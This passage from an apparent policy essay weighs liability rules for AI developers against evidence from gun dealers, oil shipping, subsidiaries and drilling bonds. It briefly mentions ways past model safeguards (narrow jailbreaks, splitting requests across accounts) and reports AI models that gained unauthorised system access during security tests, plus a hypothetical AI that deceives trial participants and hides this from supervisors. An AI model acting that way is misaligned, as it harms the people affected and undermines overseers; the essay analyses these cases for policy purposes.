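Around 1% of licensed gun dealers in the United States sell most of the guns that police recover in crimes, according to a conference abstract by the public-health researcher Webster (2003). If so, better behaviour by a small number of sellers could make a large difference. In November 1998, Chicago police sent undercover officers to suspect dealers. Many of the dozen shops that had sold the most crime guns were caught making blatantly illegal sales. Lawsuits against suspect dealers followed, and there were similar campaigns in Detroit and in Gary, Indiana.

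Webster and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, counted guns that police recovered in crimes within a year of their sale by a shop. Such a short gap suggests that something was wrong with the sale. They checked whether the count changed when the stings became public, using other cities for comparison.

In Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 58.6%). In Detroit it fell gradually, and in Gary it did not change significantly. The comparison cities had no change that matched the timing in Chicago or Detroit, so a national trend is an unlikely explanation.

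A fall of this size shows that the dealers could do a lot to keep guns from criminals. It is much less clear that they did so because of liability. Federal agents investigated the Chicago dealers after the stings, and prosecutors charged several of them. A policy brief from Johns Hopkins University, where Webster worked, credits stings "coupled with prosecutions and publicity". A dealer facing prison might well have stopped illegal sales without a lawsuit. Chicago, Detroit and Gary all had both stings and lawsuits, so comparing the cities can't separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the stings.

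The dealers were also unusually easy to improve, because they had been making sales they should have known were illegal and only had to stop. We can learn little from them about whether an honest shop can spot a future killer who passes the background check and has a plausible reason to want a rifle. The study doesn't measure shootings either, and a criminal who can't get a new gun may be able to buy or steal an old one.

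The small number of dealers involved may be the most useful fact for a manufacturer. A manufacturer that had to pay for shootings could use police records of where crime guns came from to identify the worst 1% of shops and stop supplying them. Erdil has this sort of pressure down the supply chain in mind. The Chicago study doesn't test it, because the campaign targeted dealers directly. Congress has since shielded gun manufacturers and dealers from most lawsuits that would make them pay for shootings.

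### What AI developers can see

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used their control over the models they host to restrict access to their most powerful cybersecurity tools, which could help attackers break into computer systems as well as help owners protect them.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that only about 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. In June, Anthropic launched the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 went on general release with safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed, went to a small group of security professionals and infrastructure providers. Anthropic has kept this arrangement and offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* only to organisations it has vetted.

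Fable's safeguards work on individual requests. They can block questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, so it can review an account's recent activity.

OpenAI chose to admit many more people and check each of them. In April 2026 it planned to expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) states that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. When deciding whom to admit, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, what they want to do and how much they could contribute to cybersecurity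 in general.

Individuals who want OpenAI's trusted cyber access have to show government identification and pass an identity check like those used by banks. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to log in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The key makes an account harder to steal. Unlike a gun shop, which can't disable a stolen gun, OpenAI can also close a stolen account.

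Independent figures on how often these safeguards fail are hard to find. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards send requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions, and that it found no universal jailbreak in testing, meaning a single trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. Narrower tricks may still work. An attacker could also split a job into pieces that each look harmless, or spread it over several accounts.

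The 5% figure suggests that most of the people the safeguards interrupt are harmless, though it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get through. Suppose the safeguards step in during 4% of sessions, and one session in 10,000 is malicious. Even if they caught every malicious session, 399 of every 400 interruptions would affect an innocent user. Anthropic said at the launch that it was working to reduce these false positives. A developer that had to pay for misuse, but not for users' wasted time, would have less reason to reduce them.

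Identity checks establish who someone is but not what they intend, so a qualified security researcher can pass every check and still sell what they find to criminals. But a verified user is much easier to sue or prosecute than an anonymous one, at least in countries that will cooperate. The checks therefore make user liability more effective as well as helping the developer screen users.

These programmes show that this kind of screening is practical, so a liable developer couldn't credibly argue that it had no way to know its customers. They aren't evidence that liability works, because the companies set them up while the law on AI misuse was still unsettled and had other reasons to do so, including their reputations and pressure from governments.

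Bars are probably the closest of the older cases to a hosted AI model, because a bar serves the customer repeatedly and can stop at any time. But a drunk customer usually looks drunk, while a software owner and a thief can ask a model to find the software's flaws in exactly the same words. The research on bars therefore supports making developers pay when they serve users who obviously intend harm more than it supports making them pay for every misuse. The Chicago result applies less well, because it came from dealers who were selling illegally, and a developer that already tries to screen its customers has less room for a sudden 46% improvement.

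The lesson about careless users seems more likely to apply to AI. A business that deploys an AI agent decides which files and accounts the agent can reach and how often a person checks its work. These precautions require time, and the business would probably take fewer of them if the developer paid for every accident. There is little reason to expect the same 11% effect, since pilots risk their lives and most AI users don't. A developer that hosts its model can also improve it after release, unlike the manufacturer of a 1975 aeroplane, so making the developer liable could prevent accidents with products already in use.

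A user whom OpenAI or Anthropic rejects can download an open-weight model without being screened, much as a drinker turned away from one bar can go to another. The effect of a liable developer's screening therefore depends partly on how far the best freely available models lag behind the restricted ones.

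## When the damage exceeds what the largest firm can pay

Erdil would hold the largest producer liable because it is the least likely to run out of money, but a big enough disaster would bankrupt even that company. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage and that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. He thinks somebody could do more harm than either by using AI to attack infrastructure or spread a virus, and he doubts that any AI company could pay for the damage.

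### What an AI developer could pay

Anthropic is a useful test because it published its finances in October 2026, shortly before listing its shares. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). The listing and a private placement then raised $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). Some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, so $241.5 billion is an upper estimate of what the company had afterwards. Investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

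Insurance adds little to what the largest firm can pay. In the 2024 AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil estimated that policies top out at around $10 billion.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of Katrina's cost | Share of the pandemic's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very large insurance policy | $10 billion | 8% | 0.06% |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments before listing | $122 billion | 98% | 0.8% |
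| The same, plus everything raised in the listing and placement | $241.5 billion | All | 1.5% |
| Anthropic's market value | $1.75 trillion | All | 11% |

So Friedman's doubt now looks too pessimistic for a disaster the size of Katrina. Anthropic could probably pay for the damage, whereas almost any individual user would run out of money immediately. After a pandemic, Anthropic could pay victims less than two cents on the dollar. A court might not award the full $16 trillion, because tort law doesn't compensate every kind of economic loss, but even a tenth of that would be more than six times what Anthropic had.

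The 11% in the last row is too optimistic. Market value is what investors will pay for a share of future profits, and a company can't hand future profits to victims. It would have to borrow against them or sell new shares just after causing a disaster, when customers might be leaving and governments might be shutting down its models. A bankruptcy court could give the victims shares in the reorganised company, but these would be worth only as much as what was left of the business.

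Valuations are unstable even without a disaster. In late October, Tully reported that investors expected Anthropic to be worth $1.8 to $2 trillion. By 10 November, the company was aiming for at most $1.02 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Nine days later, it closed at a valuation of $1.75 trillion.

Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic's contracts for computing power, of which the company can't cancel $441 billion (70%). Mills writes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) that if Anthropic misses some payments, it may default on other agreements and have to repay debts early.

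Suppose a Katrina-sized disaster also ruined Anthropic's business, and it went bankrupt with $241.5 billion. If it owed $125 billion to victims and $441 billion to suppliers, and all of them ranked equally, everyone would get about 43 cents on the dollar, and the victims would receive $53 billion. In practice, suppliers would claim less because they could rent much of the unused capacity to other customers, but any lenders with collateral would be paid before the victims.

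### Care under threat of bankruptcy

A company that can't pay the victims in full may still have a strong incentive to prevent a disaster, because its shareholders could lose everything. Its market value is therefore a better guide to how strongly liability deters it than to how much it could pay victims. If Anthropic's shareholders have $1.75 trillion to lose, cutting the chance of a $16 trillion pandemic by one percentage point is worth $17.5 billion to them. It is worth $160 billion to society, so the shareholders have about a ninth of the incentive they should have.

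The company has no financial incentive to make the pandemic smaller. Halving the pandemic's $16 trillion cost would save society $8 trillion, but the company would go bankrupt either way.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses this problem to argue for negligence over strict liability. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model: one with a 1% risk of $1 trillion of damage, and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer picks the more dangerous release because it would lose everything in either disaster. Under negligence, it might owe nothing if it chose the safer release, because that choice might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. A developer with $240 billion should be willing to give up as much as $2.4 billion of profit to be sure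 of owing nothing.

Ramakrishnan gives a second example in which the developer can make the disaster less likely. The developer has $5 billion and the disaster would do $200 billion of damage. He doesn't work out what the developer would do under strict liability, but the calculation is simple:

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total expected cost | Society's total expected cost |
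|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer picks the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is much better for society. So strict liability makes the developer take some care, but far too little.

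Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to go further, depending on how closely the court's idea of reasonable care tracks the risk. His numbers only partly support this. If the court accepts the advanced regime as reasonable, the developer will adopt it, because spending $50 million and owing nothing beats an expected cost of $60 million. But if the court insists on the comprehensive regime, escaping liability costs $200 million, and the developer would rather use the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. It would need more than $30 billion in assets before the comprehensive regime was worth buying, only somewhat less than the $37.5 billion needed under strict liability.

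He also argues that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that better testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin. Under strict liability they can't, so people who care less about the risk may make more of the decisions.

The main objection to a negligence standard is that nobody knows how to make very powerful AI reliably safe. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that negligence only makes developers adopt well-established precautions, while strict liability also rewards them for finding new ones. Ramakrishnan replies that a court could find it negligent to release such a dangerous model at all, though he accepts that courts sometimes dismiss claims like this.

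The prospect of bankruptcy can also make a company more reckless after a disaster. Suppose a developer has $100 billion and expects to lose a $150 billion lawsuit. It could rush out a new model with a 20% chance of earning $100 billion and a 10% chance of causing another $300 billion of damage. The gamble loses $10 billion on average, so a company that could pay for the damage would refuse it. But this developer's shareholders will get nothing unless the gamble succeeds, in which case they keep $50 billion. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan worries that an AI company in financial trouble would race even faster towards superhuman AI.

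### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers before a catastrophe, while they can still pay. If an AI system causes modest harm that could easily have been far worse, the developer would pay punitive damages for the risk it took.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

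Wentworth opposed punitive damages because a large enough penalty amounts to a ban. That objection is weaker against Weil's penalty, which is tied to the expected harm. A developer whose product was worth more than the expected harm could still afford to sell it.

The $2 billion award is right only if every deployment this risky leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the award has to be $20 billion for the developer to pay $2 billion on average. The proposal therefore works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates in *Your AI Breaks It?* that 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would let courts deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be ten times that loss.

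Covering a $16 trillion pandemic would require about 66 near misses per catastrophe if each took all of a developer's $241.5 billion, or 1,600 if the developer could pay only $10 billion each time. That many near misses seems possible for AI systems that deceive people while doing routine work, but much less likely for engineered viruses.

Some possible near misses have already happened. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and accessed somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. Under Weil's rule, a jury might have to decide whether these incidents were warnings of a catastrophe or ordinary security failures.

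Juries would find such odds very hard to estimate. Weil expects each side to bring experts, who would argue about what the developer should have believed when it deployed the system. But experts disagree widely about the dangers of AI. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI causes an extinction-level event, while a tenth of them gave 25% or more. In the clinical trial example, lowering the estimate from 0.2% to 0.02% would cut the punitive damages to $200 million, and raising it to 2% would increase them to $20 billion.

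Weil answers that regulators also have to estimate these risks, at least implicitly, and do so before anything has gone wrong, while a jury knows how the system failed. This is a good reply, but a regulator doesn't need as precise an estimate as a jury does. A $50 million test may be worth requiring whether the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 0.02% or 2%, as long as the test removes a decent fraction of the risk.

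He also thinks that random mistakes by juries are acceptable as long as juries are right on average. That is true if the developer can pay every award, but not if some awards would bankrupt it. Suppose the correct award is $200 billion, and juries award $20 billion half the time and $380 billion the other half. A developer with $240 billion would pay $130 billion on average, because it can't pay the larger award in full.

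Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award them, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the actual harm. The multiple in Weil's example is 200. He believes state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

Secrecy may be a bigger problem. Ramakrishnan points out that any liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing harm they may have caused. A developer that could owe $2 billion for a $10 million accident would have a much stronger reason not to investigate. It might also find a cheap way to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits, such as training the system to behave well in clinical trials, without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges that this could happen but sees no strong reason to expect it.

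### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman would keep ordinary damages, but if an AI developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay them in full, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. He bases this on the American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Owners of American nuclear plants share some losses in a similar way.

The other developers would pay in proportion to how risky they were. Friedman suggests estimating that risk from measures such as a company's computing use, model size and AI revenue. The agency that insures American bank deposits also uses a formula to set each bank's contribution.

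In the simplest version, rivals would pay only after the responsible company had paid everything it could. Friedman thinks this trigger is probably the cleanest way to limit moral hazard, though it may not be the best for AI. The company gains nothing from its rivals' money until it has lost all of its own, so it has at least as much reason to be careful as it does today.

However, that also means the scheme doesn't directly fix the responsible company's incentives. Ramakrishnan's developer would still go bankrupt whether it did $1 trillion or $5 trillion of damage. But its rivals would now owe the extra $4 trillion, so they would have a strong reason to stop the more dangerous release. Friedman hopes they would monitor each other, agree on safety standards and share tools for making AI systems safer. They might also insure each other and charge riskier members more, as many large American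 law firms do.

It isn't clear how well rivals could do this. They compete fiercely and keep their research secret, and a company that would owe a quarter of the excess gets only a quarter of the benefit from preventing it. Safety agreements between competitors could also break antitrust law, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption.

A more basic flaw in Friedman's formula is that it mostly measures size. Two companies that use the same amount of computing power and have equally large models and revenues owe the same share, even if one spends ten times as much on safety. A company could reduce its share by shrinking but not by being more careful. To reward care, the formula would need to include something like the results of independent safety tests, but companies would then try to look good on those tests.

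Friedman worries that bankrupting the responsible company could do more harm than good. The company might be close to a breakthrough in safety, or a less careful company might buy its staff and technology. Rivals could instead start paying once damages passed a fixed sum or a set percentage of what the company could afford, or whenever a government agency decided they should. But each of these options brings back some moral hazard. Friedman would limit it by treating the rivals' money as a loan that the company had to repay, or by cutting the company off from government grants.

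Even the combined industry might not have enough money. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's latest target for its private valuation is $1.25 trillion. Together with Anthropic's $1.75 trillion, that is less than a fifth of the cost of the pandemic, and market value overstates what either company could pay. Google and others would add to the total, but an AI catastrophe would probably reduce all their values at once. Shared liability would help most with disasters somewhat too big for one company, perhaps between a few hundred billion dollars and a trillion.

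### Requiring money in advance

The law could also stop companies from deploying a dangerous system until they prove they could pay for an accident. Weil would require liability insurance, with coverage that increases with the system's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't get insurance could deploy only if investors provided enough spare capital.

Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay for the risk straight away. If a system has a 1% chance per year of doing $10 billion of damage, full insurance should cost a bit more than $100 million a year. A developer that halved the risk would save about $50 million a year if the insurer could tell. If the insurer couldn't, compulsory insurance could make the developer less careful, since it would no longer lose its own money in an accident.

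A minimum asset requirement keeps the developer's own money at stake but shuts out small companies, including some that ought to operate. Suppose a startup with $2 billion has a product that would create $500 million of benefits, with a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so society gains from the product, but a $10 billion asset requirement would block it. Anthropic could meet that requirement 24 times over and would still leave 98% of the damage from a pandemic unpaid.

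Insurers don't seem ready to cover the rest. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that insurers would refuse. But it fits Weil's much lower estimate of what they will cover.

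Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a far smaller claim, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Copyright is very different from physical injury, so this is little evidence of how insurers would treat an accident. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover someone else's losses without limit.

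Anthropic warned that insurers may lack expertise as well as money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Weil's rule would let insurers decide which systems reach the public, and they might refuse to cover a safe system that they didn't understand. Regulators would face a similar problem, since they would have to estimate the most damage each system could do before deciding how much insurance to require.

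An insurer can also go bankrupt. If the law required $16 trillion of cover, no insurer could honestly sell it, so the requirement would amount to a ban on the product. If it required $100 billion, the premium would reflect only the first $100 billion of damage, and neither the developer nor the insurer would have a financial reason to worry about the rest.

### Harms that no court could compensate

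Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe might leave no working courts or kill so many people that no firm could pay the damages. At $10 million per death, damages for a million deaths would be $10 trillion. Weil's punitive damages are meant for these cases, but they would not help if the first serious accident were the catastrophe.

In other cases the courts would still function, but nobody would have a valid claim. In Weil's example, Meta releases an open-weight model that helps Chinese developers catch up. OpenAI, under pressure to move faster, takes less care and releases a system that hurts people. Meta's decision contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold it liable. Courts are also poorly placed to deal with AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere in elections. Finally, a victim may be unable to collect from a foreign developer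 with no assets in the victim's country.

Ramakrishnan concludes that governments must regulate the most advanced AI before it does any harm. He would require developers to investigate and reduce the risks, and give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do. In 2024 he argued that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

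Ramakrishnan also considers ways to strengthen liability, such as making directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company never hired independent evaluators. Directors couldn't pay for much of the damage, but they might care more about losing their own fortunes than about the company's bankruptcy. He thinks measures like this are worth considering but probably wouldn't be enough.

Weil would still make liability the main tool. He argues that regulators know less about AI than the companies do, and that no set of rules could currently guarantee that very powerful systems are safe. But he accepts that governments may need to approve systems before release if near misses turn out to be rare.

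Regulators may well choose the wrong rules, but they can require a precaution whether or not the company could pay for a disaster. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer with $5 billion could easily afford the $200 million comprehensive safety regime, but it wouldn't buy it under strict liability, or under negligence if the court insisted on that regime. A regulator that could check compliance could require the developer to adopt it.

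## Finding the largest producer, and firms that make themselves small

Before a court can hold the largest producer liable, it has to decide which company that is. For a shooting, it's usually the gun manufacturer, but it could be the supermarket chain that sold the gun or the mining company that supplied copper for the bullets.

The largest producer of an AI system is harder to identify. Ramakrishnan notes that several leading developers work closely with a few cloud providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft. These providers rent developers the computing power they need, and some have also bought large stakes in developers. Another company designs the chips. Any of these companies may be richer than the developer, although the developer decides what to train the model to do.

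The largest producer could also be a different company depending on whether the court measures size by cash, revenue or market value. Market values change so quickly that the largest company when a model is released might not be the largest when an accident happens, so a supplier couldn't tell in advance whether to prepare for a claim.

Developers could also escape liability by doing business with a richer company. A developer that trains its model on its own computers might be the largest company involved. If it rents computers from Microsoft instead, Microsoft is the largest, and the developer owes nothing. Residual liability would close this loophole if the developer had to pay first and Microsoft covered only the shortfall.

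### How the choice of defendant affects safety

Suppose ten AI developers each use the same number of chips from one company. Nine of them build harmless systems. The tenth, which has $1 billion, releases a model with a 1% chance per year of enabling an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. Monitoring the model's users would halve the risk and cost the developer $20 million a year.

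If the developer is liable, monitoring would cut its expected losses from $10 million a year to $5 million, so it won't spend $20 million on monitoring.

If the chip maker is liable and can't tell its customers apart, it adds $10 million a year to each developer's bill. If the dangerous developer monitored, every bill would fall by $5 million, so it would again save only $5 million and doesn't monitor. The victims get their full $10 billion instead of $1 billion, but nobody is safer, and the nine harmless developers pay most of the cost. The chip maker could make its customers promise to reimburse it, but it could never collect more than $1 billion from the developer that caused the damage.

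A liable cloud provider that could assess each customer would charge the dangerous developer the full $100 million, or $50 million if the developer monitored its users, so the developer would monitor them. Real cloud providers can probably assess their customers only partly. They know who rents their computers and can cut a customer off, but they may not see what a model does for the developer's own customers. To find out, they would need the developer's safety tests and usage records, which a developer may not want to give to a company that sells competing models.

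Courts could consider only companies with some control over the danger, which would normally exclude the chip maker. But suppliers might then avoid getting involved in safety. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) describes a lawsuit against Standard Oil over an independent contractor's negligence. The court found enough evidence of control that Standard Oil could be held liable, largely because the company had given the contractor safety manuals. Under a similar rule, a cloud provider might prefer to know as little as possible about its customers' models.

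### Hiring a smaller firm

A company that expects to be liable can try to hand the dangerous work to somebody with less money. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that make workers ill long after exposure. The delay makes liability easier to avoid, because a small firm may have closed by the time anybody gets sick. They ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980 and concluded, as quoted by Brooks, that the incentive to evade liability had caused "roughly a 20 percent increase in the number of small corporations".

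That is a very large effect, and other research is less clear. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared pollution releases across American states as their liability laws changed. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes where liability was strict, but there were not necessarily more of them. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, so firms' attempts to avoid liability don't seem to have cancelled out its deterrent effect.

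Brooks found that large oil companies did the opposite of what Ringleb and Wiggins would predict. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress raised the limits on liability for spills, and 20 of the 23 coastal states ended up with no limit. Shipping companies warned that the big oil companies would leave American waters to poorly funded operators with bad ships.

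Brooks obtained government records for roughly the 20 largest oil companies. In 1989 these companies carried 28.8% of the crude oil that moved by water within the United States. Their share jumped to 62.2% in 1990 and reached 66.7% in 1996. In Britain, where the law hadn't changed in this way, the amount that large oil companies carried rose by only 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year.

Brooks explains this with a simple model. An oil company can ship its own oil carefully or hire a carrier that has only $500 and could do $1,000 of damage. The carrier could pay only half of that, which makes hiring it look cheap. But because it has less to lose, it takes less care and has twice as many accidents, and a court may make the oil company pay what the carrier can't.

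In Brooks's example, the two firms' combined expected profit is $79 if the oil company does the shipping. If it hires the carrier, the combined profit is $86 when courts never charge the oil company for the shortfall and $76 when they always do. Hiring the carrier is therefore more profitable only if the chance of being charged is below 70%. If the damage rises to $2,000, the cutoff falls to about 57%. So raising liability can *discourage* companies from hiring poor contractors, as long as courts are reasonably likely to charge the hiring company.

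States tried to make that more likely. Florida, for example, made the owner of the oil pay any clean-up costs that the ship's owner or operator didn't, unless the ship had the proof of ability to pay that the state required. One entrepreneur offered to buy refiners' oil and own it until it arrived, for a fee of 10 cents a barrel. This might not have protected the refiners, because a New York court later held that liability under that state's law didn't depend on who owned the oil.

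Much of the jump must have happened before President Bush signed the federal law in August 1990, though, perhaps because the large companies expected it. If their share had stayed at 28.8% until then, they would have had to carry more than 100% of the oil for the rest of the year to average 62.2%. Their share of the American tanker fleet also stayed between 30% and 32% until 1992, so at first they can't have carried more of the oil by owning more of the fleet.

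### Moving the danger into a subsidiary

An oil company can carry its own oil without putting all its assets at risk. Brooks reports that many oil companies moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Exxon's tankers, for instance, went to a company called Sea-River, although Exxon denied changing the name to avoid liability.

If a subsidiary can't pay its debts, the parent company that owns it usually doesn't have to. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured how this protection affects pollution. In 1998 the Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's toxic site only if it had run the site itself or abused the corporate form. Before then, some regional courts had held parents liable merely for controlling the subsidiary, or for being able to. Others had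 already used a narrow rule, so plants in their regions served as a comparison group.

The sample covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. Akey and Appel compared plants in different regions that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Where parents gained protection, plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, while output and employment hardly changed. The increase in releases was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay, as one would expect from the judgment-proof problem.

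This is probably the best evidence on the subject, because the same parent company behaved differently depending on whether a court could reach its money. A study of chemical companies found a much bigger difference. Each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. But companies with dirtier businesses may have more reason to add layers.

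A court applying the largest-producer rule to AI should look at the whole corporate group. If a large technology company put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with $100 million, the rule would achieve very little unless the parent also had to pay.

Investors that own only part of a developer are a harder case. Protecting shareholders from liability lets people own small stakes in many companies without investigating each one. Akey and Appel cite the argument that many of these benefits don't apply to parent companies, which is why courts sometimes hold parents liable but not individual shareholders. A cloud provider with a large minority stake has some of a parent's influence but not its full control. If owning more than a fixed percentage made it liable, it would probably keep its stake just below that level.

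### Making small firms prove they can pay

Texas addressed the problem by making oil and gas drillers post bonds. A bond is a promise by a bank or insurer to pay for environmental damage, up to a set amount, if the driller doesn't. The state passed the requirement in 2001 and applied it to each driller when its yearly licence came up for renewal, starting in March 2002. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used these renewal dates to measure the requirement's effects. The state had assigned the dates, so drillers couldn't delay the rule by choosing a later one.

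Boomhower estimates that the bond rule raised the share of drillers leaving the industry by 5 or 6 percentage points, from a base of about 10% a year. Around 28% of the smallest fifth of drillers left in the first year, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. Under the rule, the number of wells that departing drillers abandoned for somebody else to clean up fell from about 0.08 per lease to about 0.025.

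Violations of environmental rules also fell by about 23%. This figure compares the years before and after the change, so other events could have contributed. But the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations by large drillers didn't change, which makes the bond rule the most likely explanation. The drillers that left also had the worst records.

Large companies can still get rid of the liability by selling old wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that wells that earn little are especially likely to be sold, often to companies that also earn little. Plugging a well at the end of its life typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, and a small owner may go bankrupt before doing it.

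The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) uses data on hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Idle wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later. Some of these sales may have had a good reason, because a small company with low costs can keep an old well profitable for longer.

Bonds haven't solved the problem in Texas. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the state had more than 12,000 abandoned wells with no known or solvent owner, 37% more than a year earlier. A campaigner quoted there blames sales to smaller and smaller companies. A bond covers damage only up to its own value, which may be less than the cost of plugging the well.

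### Charging every producer in the industry

Erdil proposes charging every producer in the industry as a remedy for companies that split up. Erdil intends this for industries where large companies already have a big cost advantage.

If each company pays according to its market share, a company with 40% of the market that split into forty companies with 1% each would still owe 40% of the damages in total. But the forty companies might not be able to pay. If the owners kept their money in a separate company that made nothing, the forty would go bankrupt after a disaster and their rivals would have to cover the loss. So Erdil's proposal would still need bonds or liability for parent companies.

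Like Friedman's proposal, it also weakens a company's incentive to be careful, because a company with 10% of the market saves only 10% of the cost of any damage it prevents.

Erdil's condition about large companies matters too. Forty small companies couldn't each afford to train a leading AI model, so a developer that split up would lose most of its business. But plenty of small companies can adapt a finished model or run it for customers, so this is the work a developer could most easily pass to somebody with no money.

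### The advantage of being big

Erdil accepts that his rule favours large companies. Smaller ones could buy insurance, but he doesn't expect this to remove their disadvantage entirely, because a smaller policy doesn't cost proportionally less to arrange.

In the earlier example, misuse costs $20 per user each year. Suppose an insurer also has to spend $100,000 a year checking a company's product and security, however many users the company has. That adds 10 cents per user for a company with a million users, but $10 per user for a company with 10,000. An insured small company would therefore have to charge nearly $10 more per user than its larger rival. Some places may also ban the kind of insurance the small company needs.

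However, ordinary liability can favour *small* companies, because they can avoid paying full damages by going bankrupt. Suppose two firms each make a product for $100 a unit, and each unit does $20 of expected harm. A firm that can pay in full has to charge $120 to cover its costs. A firm that could pay only a quarter of the damages can charge $105, and will win customers even if its product is no safer. Some of the concentration that Erdil expects would result from removing this unfair advantage.

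That seems to be what happened in Texas. Most of the production that small drillers gave up went to larger ones with better environmental records. Losing the smallest drillers probably did little harm, because a fifth of all drillers earned less than $27,000 a year, which is near the low end of what it costs to plug a single well.

Losing small AI companies could cost a lot more. Suppose the survivors raised prices by 5% in a market worth $100 billion a year, and customers bought 5% less. Customers would pay nearly $5 billion extra a year for what they still bought. Economists who count everybody's dollars equally would treat this as a transfer to shareholders, and would count only the loss from forgone purchases, about $125 million. If the rule also halved a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, it would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. So the rule looks good by the economists'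 measure but bad for customers, unless they were also the likely victims.

This calculation leaves out the new products that small companies would have invented and the political influence of a few giant AI companies. I don't think anyone can reliably estimate either, but both are reasons to use the rule only where the possible harm is very large.

### Models that anyone can download

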